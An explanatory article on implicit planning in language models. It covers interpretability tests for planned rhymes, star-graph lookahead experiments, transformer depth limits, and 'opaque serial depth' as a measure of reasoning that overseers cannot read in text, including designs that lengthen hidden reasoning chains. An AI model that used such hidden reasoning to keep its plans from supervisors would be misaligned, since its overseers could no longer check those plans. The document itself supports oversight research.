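# Implicit planning in language models: how far ahead it reaches and how it differs from explicit search

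## What planning, implicit planning and explicit search mean

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Although it works one piece at a time, it can produce things that seem to require planning, such as a rhyming couplet or a program that runs. Implicit planning, which some researchers call latent planning, takes place in the model's internal numerical states and leaves no written plan. Explicit search is the older procedure of listing possible actions, working out what each would lead to and comparing the results, either in text the model writes or in a separate program.

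People who supervise AI systems can read a written plan and object to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that supervisors could miss a plan in the model's internal states. How much this matters depends on how far ahead implicit plans reach, which researchers have measured in several units that can't be converted into one another.

### How a language model produces text

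Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are one token each, but words in other languages are split more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in very large amounts of text.

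Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer revises these lists. The intermediate numbers are called hidden activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process information within each position. After the final layer, the network converts the activations at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

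Attention lets a position draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it because, as lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) explain, guessing the next word is easy if the system can already see it. The network scores every pair of positions, sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity and then converts the scores into weights, so later tokens get a weight of zero. This helps researchers study planning. If the activations at the end of one line of verse contain information about the last word of the next line, that information must be a prediction, because the word itself cannot have affected them. Later positions can also attend to the end of the first line, so the prediction stays available while the model produces the words in between.

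A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it produces one next token. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many computations can build on one another within a pass. A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning as tokens before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Each token is fed back in as input, so the next pass can start from an intermediate result instead of deriving it again. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) therefore defines a system's opaque serial depth as the longest stretch of computation between readable points such as these tokens.

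### What counts as planning

Planning means representing an action's future consequences and choosing the action because of them. A chess player who castles early out of habit may benefit from it ten moves later, but did not plan that benefit, because it was not the reason for the move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning in an artificial agent. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. A search generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. An agent that recalls a memorised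 route has a plan but has not searched.

When a language model writes text, its action is the next token. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning for a goal token into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents some property of the goal token at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to generate the tokens in between. The paper calls planning implicit if its representations are part of the hidden activations, and explicit if they are outputs of the model. By this definition, an outline that a model writes before an essay is explicit planning. It is explicit search only if the text also sets out alternatives and compares where they lead.

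The choice between "a" and "an" illustrates both stages. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the words "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model has to write the article first, and "an" is right only if the noun begins with a vowel sound. A model that represents "accountant" before it writes the article, and writes "an" for that reason, is planning one word beyond the one it is about to write.

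The same researchers give an example that fails the test. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would probably have come next anyway. The early representation of "Austin" doesn't shape the text leading up to it, so the backward stage is missing.

This is why researchers separate two kinds of evidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to read specific information from the hidden activations. An intervention changes the activations to test whether the output changes too. A successful probe shows that information about the future is present, but not that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers hold information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but that what they write depends on the last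 word before the break.

Whether a model counts as planning can also depend on how strict the test is. Maar and colleagues shift the average activation at one position and look for changes in the rhyme and in the words that lead up to it. They find implicit planning this way in models from 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) upwards. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a stricter test. They look for a specific internal feature that encodes the future word, and suppressing that feature must change the next token, alter the words in between and remove the future word from the output. They found no such feature when Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, completed a couplet, and concluded that it improvised its rhyme at the end of the line.

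None of these tests for language models requires the model to evaluate consequences, which is the second of Bush and colleagues' conditions. A model can choose a final word and write towards it without comparing that word with any other. Evidence of implicit planning is therefore not necessarily evidence of search, and there is a case for treating the two as separate capabilities. A network that doesn't write out a search may still do something like it internally. Bush and colleagues describe their game-playing agent as having learned a procedure that resembles a search running forwards and backwards at once.

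### Three horizons

A planning horizon is how far ahead a plan reaches. Researchers in this field use the term for three different quantities, so a figure is hard to interpret without its unit.

One measure of how far ahead a model plans is the number of tokens. Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Nainani and colleagues put the distance at six tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they investigated, and they note that their tools may have missed others.

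A different measure is the number of latent steps, which are inferences that each depend on the one before and that the network makes without writing them down. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) counts them with star graphs, in which several equally long branches leave one source node. The model receives the source, a target at the end of one branch, and a list of the graph's connections. It must name the first node on the target's branch.

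A graph has two branches, 4→9→2→7 and 4→1→6→3, where the source is 4 and the target is 3. From the source, nodes 9 and 1 look alike, so a guess between them is right half the time. One reliable method is to work backwards from the target. The connection 6→3 gives node 6, 1→6 gives node 1, and 4→1 confirms that node 1 is next to the source, so the answer is 1. Each step needs the result of the previous one, and a model that answers at once must fit all three into a single forward pass.

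The third quantity is the number of actions in a finished plan. In Sokoban, a puzzle that researchers often use to study planning, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. Suppose a box is two squares to the left of its target and the player stands between them. With open floor around the box, the player can go up, left, left and down to get behind it, then push right twice. That plan has six actions, and the first brings neither the box nor the player closer to the target. Some pushes, such as one into a corner, cannot be undone, so a careless early move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

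The table also includes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model inferred Texas and then Austin, without writing "Texas". When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed to Sacramento.

| Task | Tokens ahead | Latent steps | Actions in the plan |
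|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme ready at the line break | 6 | about 2 (sound, then word) | does not apply |
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | 1 | 2 | does not apply |
| Star graph with branches of three nodes | 1 | 3 | does not apply |
| Sokoban detour | depends on the solver | depends on the solver | 6 |

The figure in one column can't be used to work out the figure in another. The rhyme and the Dallas question need about the same number of dependent inferences, but the model prepares a word six tokens away for the rhyme and the very next token for the Dallas question. The star graph needs more inferences than the rhyme but reaches less far into the text. The number of actions is also separate from how far ahead the model looks. A cook who follows a printed recipe of forty steps carries out a long plan while looking only one step ahead. A language model that writes down its progress can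 similarly carry out a long plan with a little computation in each forward pass.

### A worked example of search

Theories of problem-solving often describe planning as a search through a decision tree. *Approximate planning in spatial search* gives the usual terms. The tree starts at a root, its nodes are possible future states, and its edges are the actions that lead from one state to the next. A leaf is a state where the search ends.

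In a two-player game, the tree has to include the opponent's replies. The standard method is minimax. Suppose a player can make move A or move B, the opponent has two replies to each, and a higher number is better for the player.

| Move | Looks worth at once | After one reply | After the other reply | Value after minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

A player who looks one move ahead compares 5 with 3 and picks A. A player who looks two moves ahead starts from the replies. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, so A is really worth the smaller of 1 and 4, which is 1. B is worth the smaller of 2 and 6, which is 2. The player passes these values back up the tree and takes the larger:

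max(min(1, 4), min(2, 6)) = max(1, 2) = 2

B is the better move. The method depends on predicting what the opponent will do. If the opponent replied at random in the same tree, A would average 2.5 and B would average 4. B would still be the choice, but this time because its average is higher.

This tree has four endings. A tree with 30 options at each of four turns would have 810,000, so a searcher needs ways to save work. One way is pruning, or leaving out parts of the tree. A player who has worked out that B is worth 2, and then sees that one reply to A leaves 1, can ignore the other reply because A is worth at most 1. Another way is to limit the depth of the search. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) describes a scheme in which people and machines simulate the future up to some point and then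 use habitual values as stand-ins for what comes after. The 5 and the 3 in the table are stand-ins of this kind, and relying on them here leads to the wrong move.

Suppose a language model is given this position and answers B. It may have written out the four endings and compared them, which is explicit search. It may have computed the replies in its hidden activations during a single forward pass. Or it may have learned in training to favour moves like B, without representing the replies. All three produce the same answer, so we cannot tell from a correct move alone which one happened.

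To test whether a network uses the replies or relies on habit, researchers could find where it represents the ending worth 1 and change that value to 3. A would then be worth 3, and B would still be worth 2. A network that uses the replies should switch to A, while one that relies on habit should keep answering B.

### What researchers disagree about

Xu and colleagues report that in implicit planning, models they trained on star graphs of one fixed depth, with only final answers to learn from, managed at most five latent steps. GPT-5.4, which they could only prompt with examples, reached seven. Other studies report deeper lookahead. Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of shallow and deep problems and, according to Xu and colleagues, got near-perfect results over at least 15 steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network in which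 each added layer doubles the distance over which it can check whether a target is reachable. These findings are compatible because they concern different things. The five-step limit concerns discovery, which is finding a multi-step strategy from final answers alone. Mixed training made discovery easier, since a model could learn the short cases first and extend them, so its result is better evidence about execution, which is carrying out a strategy already learned. The doubling construction concerns what a network's layers can represent. The rhyme studies measure distance in tokens, not latent steps, so a word prepared six tokens in advance is not evidence for or against the five-step limit.

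## How many steps a network of fixed depth can compute

In one forward pass, a transformer with 60 layers can build on its own results at most 60 times in a row. Each layer works from the output of the layer below, so a result from layer 10 can affect layers 11 to 60 but not layers 1 to 9. A longer text doesn't raise this limit, because layer 11 can use what layer 10 computed at earlier tokens but not what layers 11 to 60 computed there. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, of Google DeepMind, explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that an ordinary transformer can pass a result from its late layers to its early ones only by writing a token.

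A network's fixed depth limits how many operations can depend on one another. The network could still work out a plan with more steps than this limit, because a single operation may cover several steps.

### Two ways to follow a path

Suppose a network must find where a path leads, and the input lists the path's connections in shuffled order. The simplest method tracks one current node. Layer 1 looks up the connection that leaves the starting node, layer 2 looks up the connection that leaves the next node, and so on. With this method, eight layers follow eight connections, or hops.

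Another method works on the whole path at once. In the path A→B→C→D→E, for example, the network starts with a record for each node containing the next node, so A's record contains B and C's contains D. The first layer adds the contents of B's record to A's, which then reaches C, and the contents of D's record to C's, which then reaches E. The second layer adds the contents of C's record to A's, which then reaches E, four hops away. Each layer joins two segments of equal length, so the reach doubles.

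| Layers | Hops covered, one per layer | Hops covered by merging segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 2^8 = 256 |

Saparov and colleagues, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), found evidence that small transformers can learn the merging method.

Merging segments takes more width than following one hop at a time. Width is the length of the list of numbers the network keeps for each token. The network has to keep a record for every node because the segments it will use aren't known in advance. On a single path, each record holds the name of one other node. In a graph with 1,000 nodes and many branches, a record may have to cover every node within reach, which takes up to 1,000 yes-or-no entries in each of 1,000 records.

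Merging also needs enough numerical precision to tell the nodes apart, which takes at least 10 binary digits for 1,000 nodes. Attention has to pick out the right record instead of blending several.

The order of the text also matters. A's record has to draw on B's, which may come later in the input, and language models normally can't attend to later tokens. When B's record does come later, the network can't merge the two unless it has somewhere else to store the merged segment. For this reason, Saparov and colleagues let every token in their models attend to every other token. Eight layers could reach 256 hops if the network met all of these requirements and spent no layers on anything else.

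### What more depth and written reasoning add

Theorists study these limits by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their size grows only moderately as the input gets longer. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in this class. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that theorists commonly conjecture that TC0 circuits can't determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected, though nobody has proved this.

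The conjecture concerns graphs of unlimited size. A fixed network may still handle every graph up to some size, and *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites a study in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how the size depends on the number of layers. They describe a transformer that determines whether one node can reach another in any graph of n nodes. It needs

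layers = 18 + 2⌈log2 n⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Eighteen layers prepare the input and read out the answer. The others work in pairs, and each pair doubles the reach. In the first layer of a pair, the network takes every combination of three nodes i, k and j and checks whether it has already found a route from i to k and another from k to j. In the second layer, it records that i reaches j if any choice of k worked.

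A graph of 128 nodes takes 18 + 2 × 7 = 32 layers, which is the depth of some small open models. A network with 80 layers would be deep enough for about 2.1 billion nodes, but a graph of n nodes also requires n^3 padding tokens, which are blank tokens that serve as workspace. That is 2,097,152 tokens for 128 nodes and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion, so the 2.1 billion figure has no practical meaning. The construction also requires some tokens to attend to later ones, which they can't do in an ordinary language model.

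Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input size is therefore enough to solve connectivity, given sufficient workspace, and is probably also necessary. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) links transformers to parallel computers that work in rounds, and researchers conjecture that the number of rounds these computers need for connectivity also grows at least logarithmically.

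Merrill and Sabharwal also tested how depth affects what transformers learn in practice. The task was to give the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects after each shuffle. A network can merge shuffles much as it merges path segments, by combining the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then joining the two results. The researchers trained models of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and found the longest series that each depth could handle with at least 95% accuracy.

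Doubling the number of shuffles took about 4.8 more layers. On the fitted line, 12 layers handle about 55 shuffles and 24 layers about 310, which is well over one shuffle per layer. Extra width helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. The depth results are good evidence that training can find methods faster than one step per layer. However, the training data gave the correct answer after every shuffle, which probably made the method easier to learn than from final answers alone.

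Some problems have no such shortcut. If another standard conjecture holds, even logarithmic depth isn't enough to compute the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the same is true of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which actions lead to new situations with certain probabilities. They take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. Following a path is unusually easy because two segments can be joined into a longer one without deciding which action is better. A planner that has to compare actions at every stage may get much less from each layer than the doubling suggests.

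Chain of thought adds computation by spreading it over many forward passes, but writing a few tokens doesn't fundamentally change what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays within TC0 if the number of tokens it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input length. There are few enough possible chains of that length that a shallow circuit could check them all in parallel. Adding the same number of layers does make a fundamental difference, because each layer updates the representation at every position at once, while each written step adds only one token.

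Longer chains of thought let a transformer compute much more. Saparov and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Merrill and Sabharwal with showing that a transformer with chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Like the results about depth, this shows what a transformer could do with the right weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but not that training would find them.

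### Lookahead during a written search

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, from November 2026, describes a model that combines hidden computation with written steps. The model writes out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the target or a dead end, and backs up from a dead end to try another branch. Before each written move, the model's layers check whether the target lies within a certain distance. If the target can be reached within that distance through one of the next nodes, the model moves to that node. Otherwise it continues the depth-first search.

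The paper proves that for any k of at least 3, a transformer with k layers can look ahead by

1 + 2^(k−3) steps.

Three layers give a lookahead of 2, four give 3, five give 5 and eight give 33. Eight layers would give 256 if each one doubled the lookahead, but only the layers between the second and the last do. The first organises the list of connections, the second collects each node's immediate neighbours, and the last chooses the move. In the star graph from the first section, whose branches have three nodes each, four layers would be enough to pick the right branch at once. Eight would be enough for branches of 33 nodes.

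This is a proof that suitable weights exist, and it relies on generous assumptions: attention runs in both directions, and the width grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the graph. The check also tests only whether the target is in range, so the model's route may be longer than necessary.

The same paper also proves a theorem about training, but only for a two-layer network that searches without this lookahead, so it doesn't prove that training can produce the doubling. The researchers set the first layer by hand and trained the attention in the second on written searches of a single graph, averaged over every way of relabelling its nodes. From a carefully chosen starting point, training leads to a correct depth-first search on graphs the network hasn't seen.

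### Opaque serial depth

Layers are an awkward unit for comparing networks of different designs, because it isn't obvious whether rescaling the activations should count as a layer, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simpler one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead treat the whole computation as a circuit in which each gate combines at most two numbers, and they mark the points that people can read, such as tokens. A network's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit is needed because an enormous table of every possible input and its answer would otherwise make any network look shallow.

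Much of the depth comes from adding numbers. A circuit can add eight numbers in three rounds, by adding four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes about log2 n rounds. In a small example from the paper, a network takes one number as input and has two hidden layers of four units each. The first layer has a depth of 2, for a multiplication and an activation function. The second has a depth of 4 because it also adds four numbers, and the output has a depth of 3, for a total of 9.

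Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is generally infeasible, so the researchers calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The length of the text makes little difference, since doubling it adds only 20 to the bound for the largest model.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version of the measure for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It mainly adds a rule for deciding what counts as readable. Tokens count if the model learned their meanings in initial training on text or other material that people can understand. They stop counting if developers add a large set of new symbols without such meanings, or train the model to use words as a code for its hidden activations.

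Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, which helps when choosing a design. But the rule doesn't depend on what the trained model writes. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable, so a low figure doesn't guarantee that people can follow the model's reasoning.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

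depth ≈ layers × (4 log2 width + log2 context + 17)

Context is the number of tokens in the input, and the logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has log2 width = 13 and log2 context = 17. This gives

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

The logarithms come mostly from the sums in each layer. The constant 17 covers smaller operations and some typical proportions, such as multi-layer perceptrons four times as wide as the rest of the network. Doubling the context adds 60 to the total and doubling the width adds 240, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total to 10,320, so the measure largely depends on the layer count in ordinary models. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model with chain of thought exceeds 17,000.

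One planning step takes many of the 5,160 operations, because each operation only combines two numbers. To follow a single connection in a graph, or one hop, the network has to compare a query with every token in the context, weight the matches and add up the results. If a hop uses one full layer, it takes 86 operations, and the model has room for 60 hops. If each hop uses three layers, the model has room for 20.

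The figure of 5,160 dependent operations isn't an upper limit on planning steps either. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula allows a 60-layer network to handle a graph of 2^21 nodes (about 2 million), and a path through such a graph could have far more than 5,160 hops. In principle, then, a network can check a path with more hops than it has dependent operations, though the number of padding tokens required would make this impossible in practice.

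### Designs that raise the bound

The bound for an ordinary transformer holds because hidden results only move up through a fixed number of layers. Several newer designs let them move another way.

A looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers. Two layers run at the start, four form a block that repeats, and two run at the end. With 32 loops the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and users can change the number of loops without retraining.

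To see what the loops contributed, the researchers trained a version without them on the same data. At an early stage of training, the looped model got 9.0% of a set of school mathematics problems right, and the version without loops got 1.8%. Both could write out their reasoning, so the difference doesn't measure hidden reasoning alone. With eight loops, the fully trained model got close to its best score on a test of everyday common sense, but it benefited from more loops on harder tests.

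A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one. Sheffield and colleagues point out that running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. A looped model's depth depends on the number of loops, which still limits how many steps it can compute for each token.

Feeding hidden states back as input has a larger effect. Meta's Coconut feeds the final hidden activations straight back into the first layer instead of turning them into a token. The model can repeat this many times before it writes anything, and each repetition adds the depth of a whole forward pass. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) classes Coconut with methods whose reasoning takes up more of the context as it gets longer, whereas extra loops take up none.

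| Design, using the 60-layer example | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 5,160 |
| All layers run four times per token | 20,640 |
| Hidden state fed back for 1,000 steps | 5,160,000 |

Recurrence of this kind doesn't always add so much depth. Mamba, a type of language model, carries a hidden state from one token to the next, but the same calculation can be done in parallel, adding depth that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. No similar shortcut is known for Coconut.

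A memory-saving change can also remove the limit on each token. Transformers cache the information that later tokens use when they attend to earlier ones. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that a looped model normally needs separate cache entries for every loop, so its cache grows in proportion to the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues made the cache smaller by letting loops share entries. If the cache has space for 16 loops, the 17th loop overwrites what the first one stored.

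Suppose the model runs 32 loops for each token. When it starts the next token, the first loop reads the entry for loop 1, which holds the result of loop 17 from the previous token. A late result has reached an early stage of the computation without becoming text. It can pass through another 16 loops and move on to the next token in the same way. After 100 tokens, the longest chain could run through about 1,600 loops, although each token had only 32.

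Sheffield and colleagues conclude that depth in such a design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A statement about a model's depth, such as OpenAI's about GPT-6 Astra, is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether the figure covers one token or the whole response. A model also may not use the longer chains of reasoning that the design makes possible. Geiping and colleagues introduced the sharing after training and found that it didn't lower the model's score on a conversation test, but they didn't test whether the model used the longer chains.

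### Why theory doesn't predict a limit of five or seven steps

Theory establishes that an ordinary transformer can carry out only a limited amount of dependent computation before it writes a token, but not that the limit is the five or seven latent steps that Xu and colleagues reported. A 60-layer model that used three layers for every hop would have room for 20 hops, and one that merged segments could cover many more. The number of layers might be the obstacle in a very shallow network, but in a deep one, a limit of five steps suggests that the model uses many layers for each step or hasn't learned a method that makes good use of them. We can't distinguish between these two explanations by counting layers.

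## Whether next-token training can teach lookahead

A network can have enough layers to look several steps ahead and still not learn to. Researchers often study this with star graphs, where the only real decision is which branch to take. Models trained in the usual way on complete answers fail at this decision. Researchers disagree about whether the failure comes from next-token prediction itself or from the choice of training examples.

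### A star graph with three branches

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example in which three branches of three nodes each leave node 4. That makes 10 nodes and 9 connections, which the model receives in a shuffled order such as this:

2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1, 5→10, 8→2, 4→9

The model also receives the source, 4, and the target, 7. It has to write out the path 4, 8, 2, 7, so the first node after the source is 8.

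As in the two-branch example in the first section, nothing near the source reveals the answer. Nodes 8, 5 and 9 each have one incoming and one outgoing connection, and the node numbers and the order of the list are random. A model that guesses among the three will be right a third of the time.

Working back from the target, through node 2 to node 8, gives the answer. This involves no choices, because every node except the source has exactly one connection leading into it. A model could also work forwards, but it might have to follow all three branches to find the one that ends at 7. After the model has written 8, the rest of the path needs no lookahead, since only one connection leaves 8 and only one leaves 2.

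### How showing the correct path creates a shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced this task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They argue that training can fail to teach a model to predict each token well. Earlier critics of language models assumed that training succeeds at this, and pointed out that small errors still add up when a model continues from its own output. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

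During training, a model doesn't continue from its own output. It sees the correct text up to some point and predicts the next token, which researchers call teacher forcing. The example above gives the model three predictions to learn from, apart from the source itself:

| Part of the path the model sees | Node to predict | Simplest method that works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace back from the target |
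| 4, 8 | 2 | Look up the connection that leaves 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Look up the connection that leaves 2 |

The model has to look ahead only to predict 8. It can copy each of the other nodes from the list of connections, because the training text has already given it the preceding node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

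Models learn the lookup quickly, which reduces what they can learn from the rest of the path. Training adjusts a model in proportion to its loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that has mastered the lookup gives 2 and 7 a probability close to 1, so its loss on them is close to 0 and it learns nothing more from them. If it splits its probability evenly among three branches, its loss on the first node is −ln(1/3), or about 1.1, and all further learning about lookahead has to come from that one prediction.

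Partial progress does not improve that prediction. Suppose the model has to find the right operation for each of three steps, with ten candidates per step. Only one of the 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations produces the right node, and a model with two correct operations does no better than a model with none. With l steps and C candidates per step, there are C^l combinations, so the number grows exponentially with the length of the branch.

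Bachmann and Nagarajan use this to prove that learning takes exponential time, but only under certain assumptions. They acknowledge that a model biased toward using the same operation at every step would have only ten candidates to try. Tracing back through a star graph repeats the same operation, so the argument is weaker for this task than for one where each step needs a different operation.

### What the first experiments found

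Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models: a 12-layer transformer with random initial weights, GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer already pretrained on ordinary text, and a Mamba model. Each model saw 200,000 graphs, and the test graphs had the same number and length of branches as the training graphs. A model couldn't succeed by memorising the training graphs, because with two branches and labels from 0 to 99, there are roughly 10^18 ways to number even the smallest graph and choose its target.

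All three models fitted the training data except on the largest graphs, but they did no better than guessing on new graphs. The table gives GPT-2 Large's percentage accuracy under four kinds of training. Path length includes the source node.

| Branches | Path length | Guessing | Standard training | First node only | Path hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
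| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

To check that the models were using the shortcut, the researchers started them on a randomly chosen branch. On graphs with up to ten branches, the models followed that branch to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the target.

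Learning the shortcut might have interfered with predicting the first node, even if that task was otherwise easy to learn. Or it might have left the model with only the first node to learn, which was hard on its own. Training on the first node alone distinguishes between these explanations because there is no later path to copy. GPT-2 Large still did no better than guessing, which supports the second explanation.

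In the reversed version, the models write the path from the target to the source, so each prediction is a single lookup and requires no lookahead. The high scores on this version show that the models can follow connections, but not that they can plan.

Hiding the path is a better test. The researchers replaced the path nodes the model would normally see with identical blank tokens, so it had to predict the whole path from the graph and the question. GPT-2 Large succeeded on four of the six kinds of graph, including one with paths of ten nodes, so it must have worked out the first node without seeing any of the path. It also learned the later nodes sooner than the earlier ones, which suggests it was learning to work back from the target. However, the smaller transformer succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba succeeded on none. Where the models failed, they usually couldn't even fit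 the training data.

### Changing the examples

Frydenlund's first paper confirmed the failure. Frydenlund trained a small ordinary language model 11 times on each of four graph sizes, using 2 million training graphs instead of 200,000, and none of the 44 runs succeeded. Networks in which every token can attend to every other did better. With a larger network of this kind, 2 of 11 runs succeeded on graphs with five branches. When Frydenlund also added copies of each training graph with different targets, all 11 runs succeeded. The copies made it harder for the network to rely on accidental links between a target and other nodes in the graph.

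Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got ordinary one-way language models to learn the task by making several changes to the examples. The models had eight layers and trained on 100 million freshly generated graphs. They still failed on the original version of the task, even with only nine nodes.

One change was to hide some of the path during training. Suppose the model in the earlier example is given 4 and a blank, and has to predict 2. It can't follow the connection from 8 because 8 is hidden, but it can find 2 by going back one connection from the target. Going back one more would reach 8, so learning to predict 2 teaches the model part of what it needs to predict 8.

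Another change left the whole path visible but allowed the target to be any node on the correct branch. If the target is 8, it is already the first node. If it is 2, the model has to go back one connection to reach the first node, and if it is 7, two connections. Training on branches of several lengths also worked. In all these cases, the model can learn a short version of the problem first and then extend it.

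The model could still use the shortcut when Frydenlund varied the target or the branch length, so blocking it isn't necessary. Frydenlund argues that success depends on whether the examples break the problem into smaller parts. This partly agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation, since in both accounts the first node alone gives too little information to learn from. But if next-token training succeeds when the examples include easier versions of the problem, it can't be the whole cause of the failure.

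Training on smaller versions of the problem doesn't always help, though. Frydenlund also trained models on trees, whose branches split again, and tested them on stars. Both kinds of tree he used contain smaller versions of the star problem, but models trained on trees that split at most two ways at a time succeeded, while those trained on trees that split as many ways as the star mostly failed. Frydenlund suspects that the wider trees taught models to guess evenly among branches, and leaves open why breaking the task down should be necessary.

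Other details of the set-up also mattered. When Frydenlund varied the target but kept a fixed set of training graphs, a larger range of node numbers and the question placed after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. An earlier team had reported that varying the target didn't work, but with a success rate this low, a few failed runs are weak evidence that a method can't work.

One of Frydenlund's experiments raises the question of whether the difficulty involves planning at all. The models first had to list the first node of each branch with its last. For the graph above, the pairs are 5 and 6, 8 and 7, and 9 and 3. Listing these pairs involves no choice between branches, yet only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could put the first nodes in order but couldn't match each one to its last node.

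Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the branches, not planning. But a planner that chooses a branch by where it ends has to work out where that is, so reconstructing the branches is part of planning. The experiment is better evidence that this is the hard part than that the problem involves no planning.

### Training on a mixture of depths

Saparov and colleagues trained their models to predict only the next node on the path. The models had no path to copy from, but they also had to learn from a single prediction, which had not been enough in the experiments above. They still learned to search almost perfectly, and the main reason seems to be the choice of training graphs.

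The researchers measured each graph's lookahead, the number of steps a model must search from the source before it can be sure of the next node. The lookahead is 3 in the three-branch example, but it would be 1 if the two wrong branches ended after one step, because the model could rule them out at once. Most graphs with randomly placed connections have a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and a model trained on these did badly when it had to look five steps ahead.

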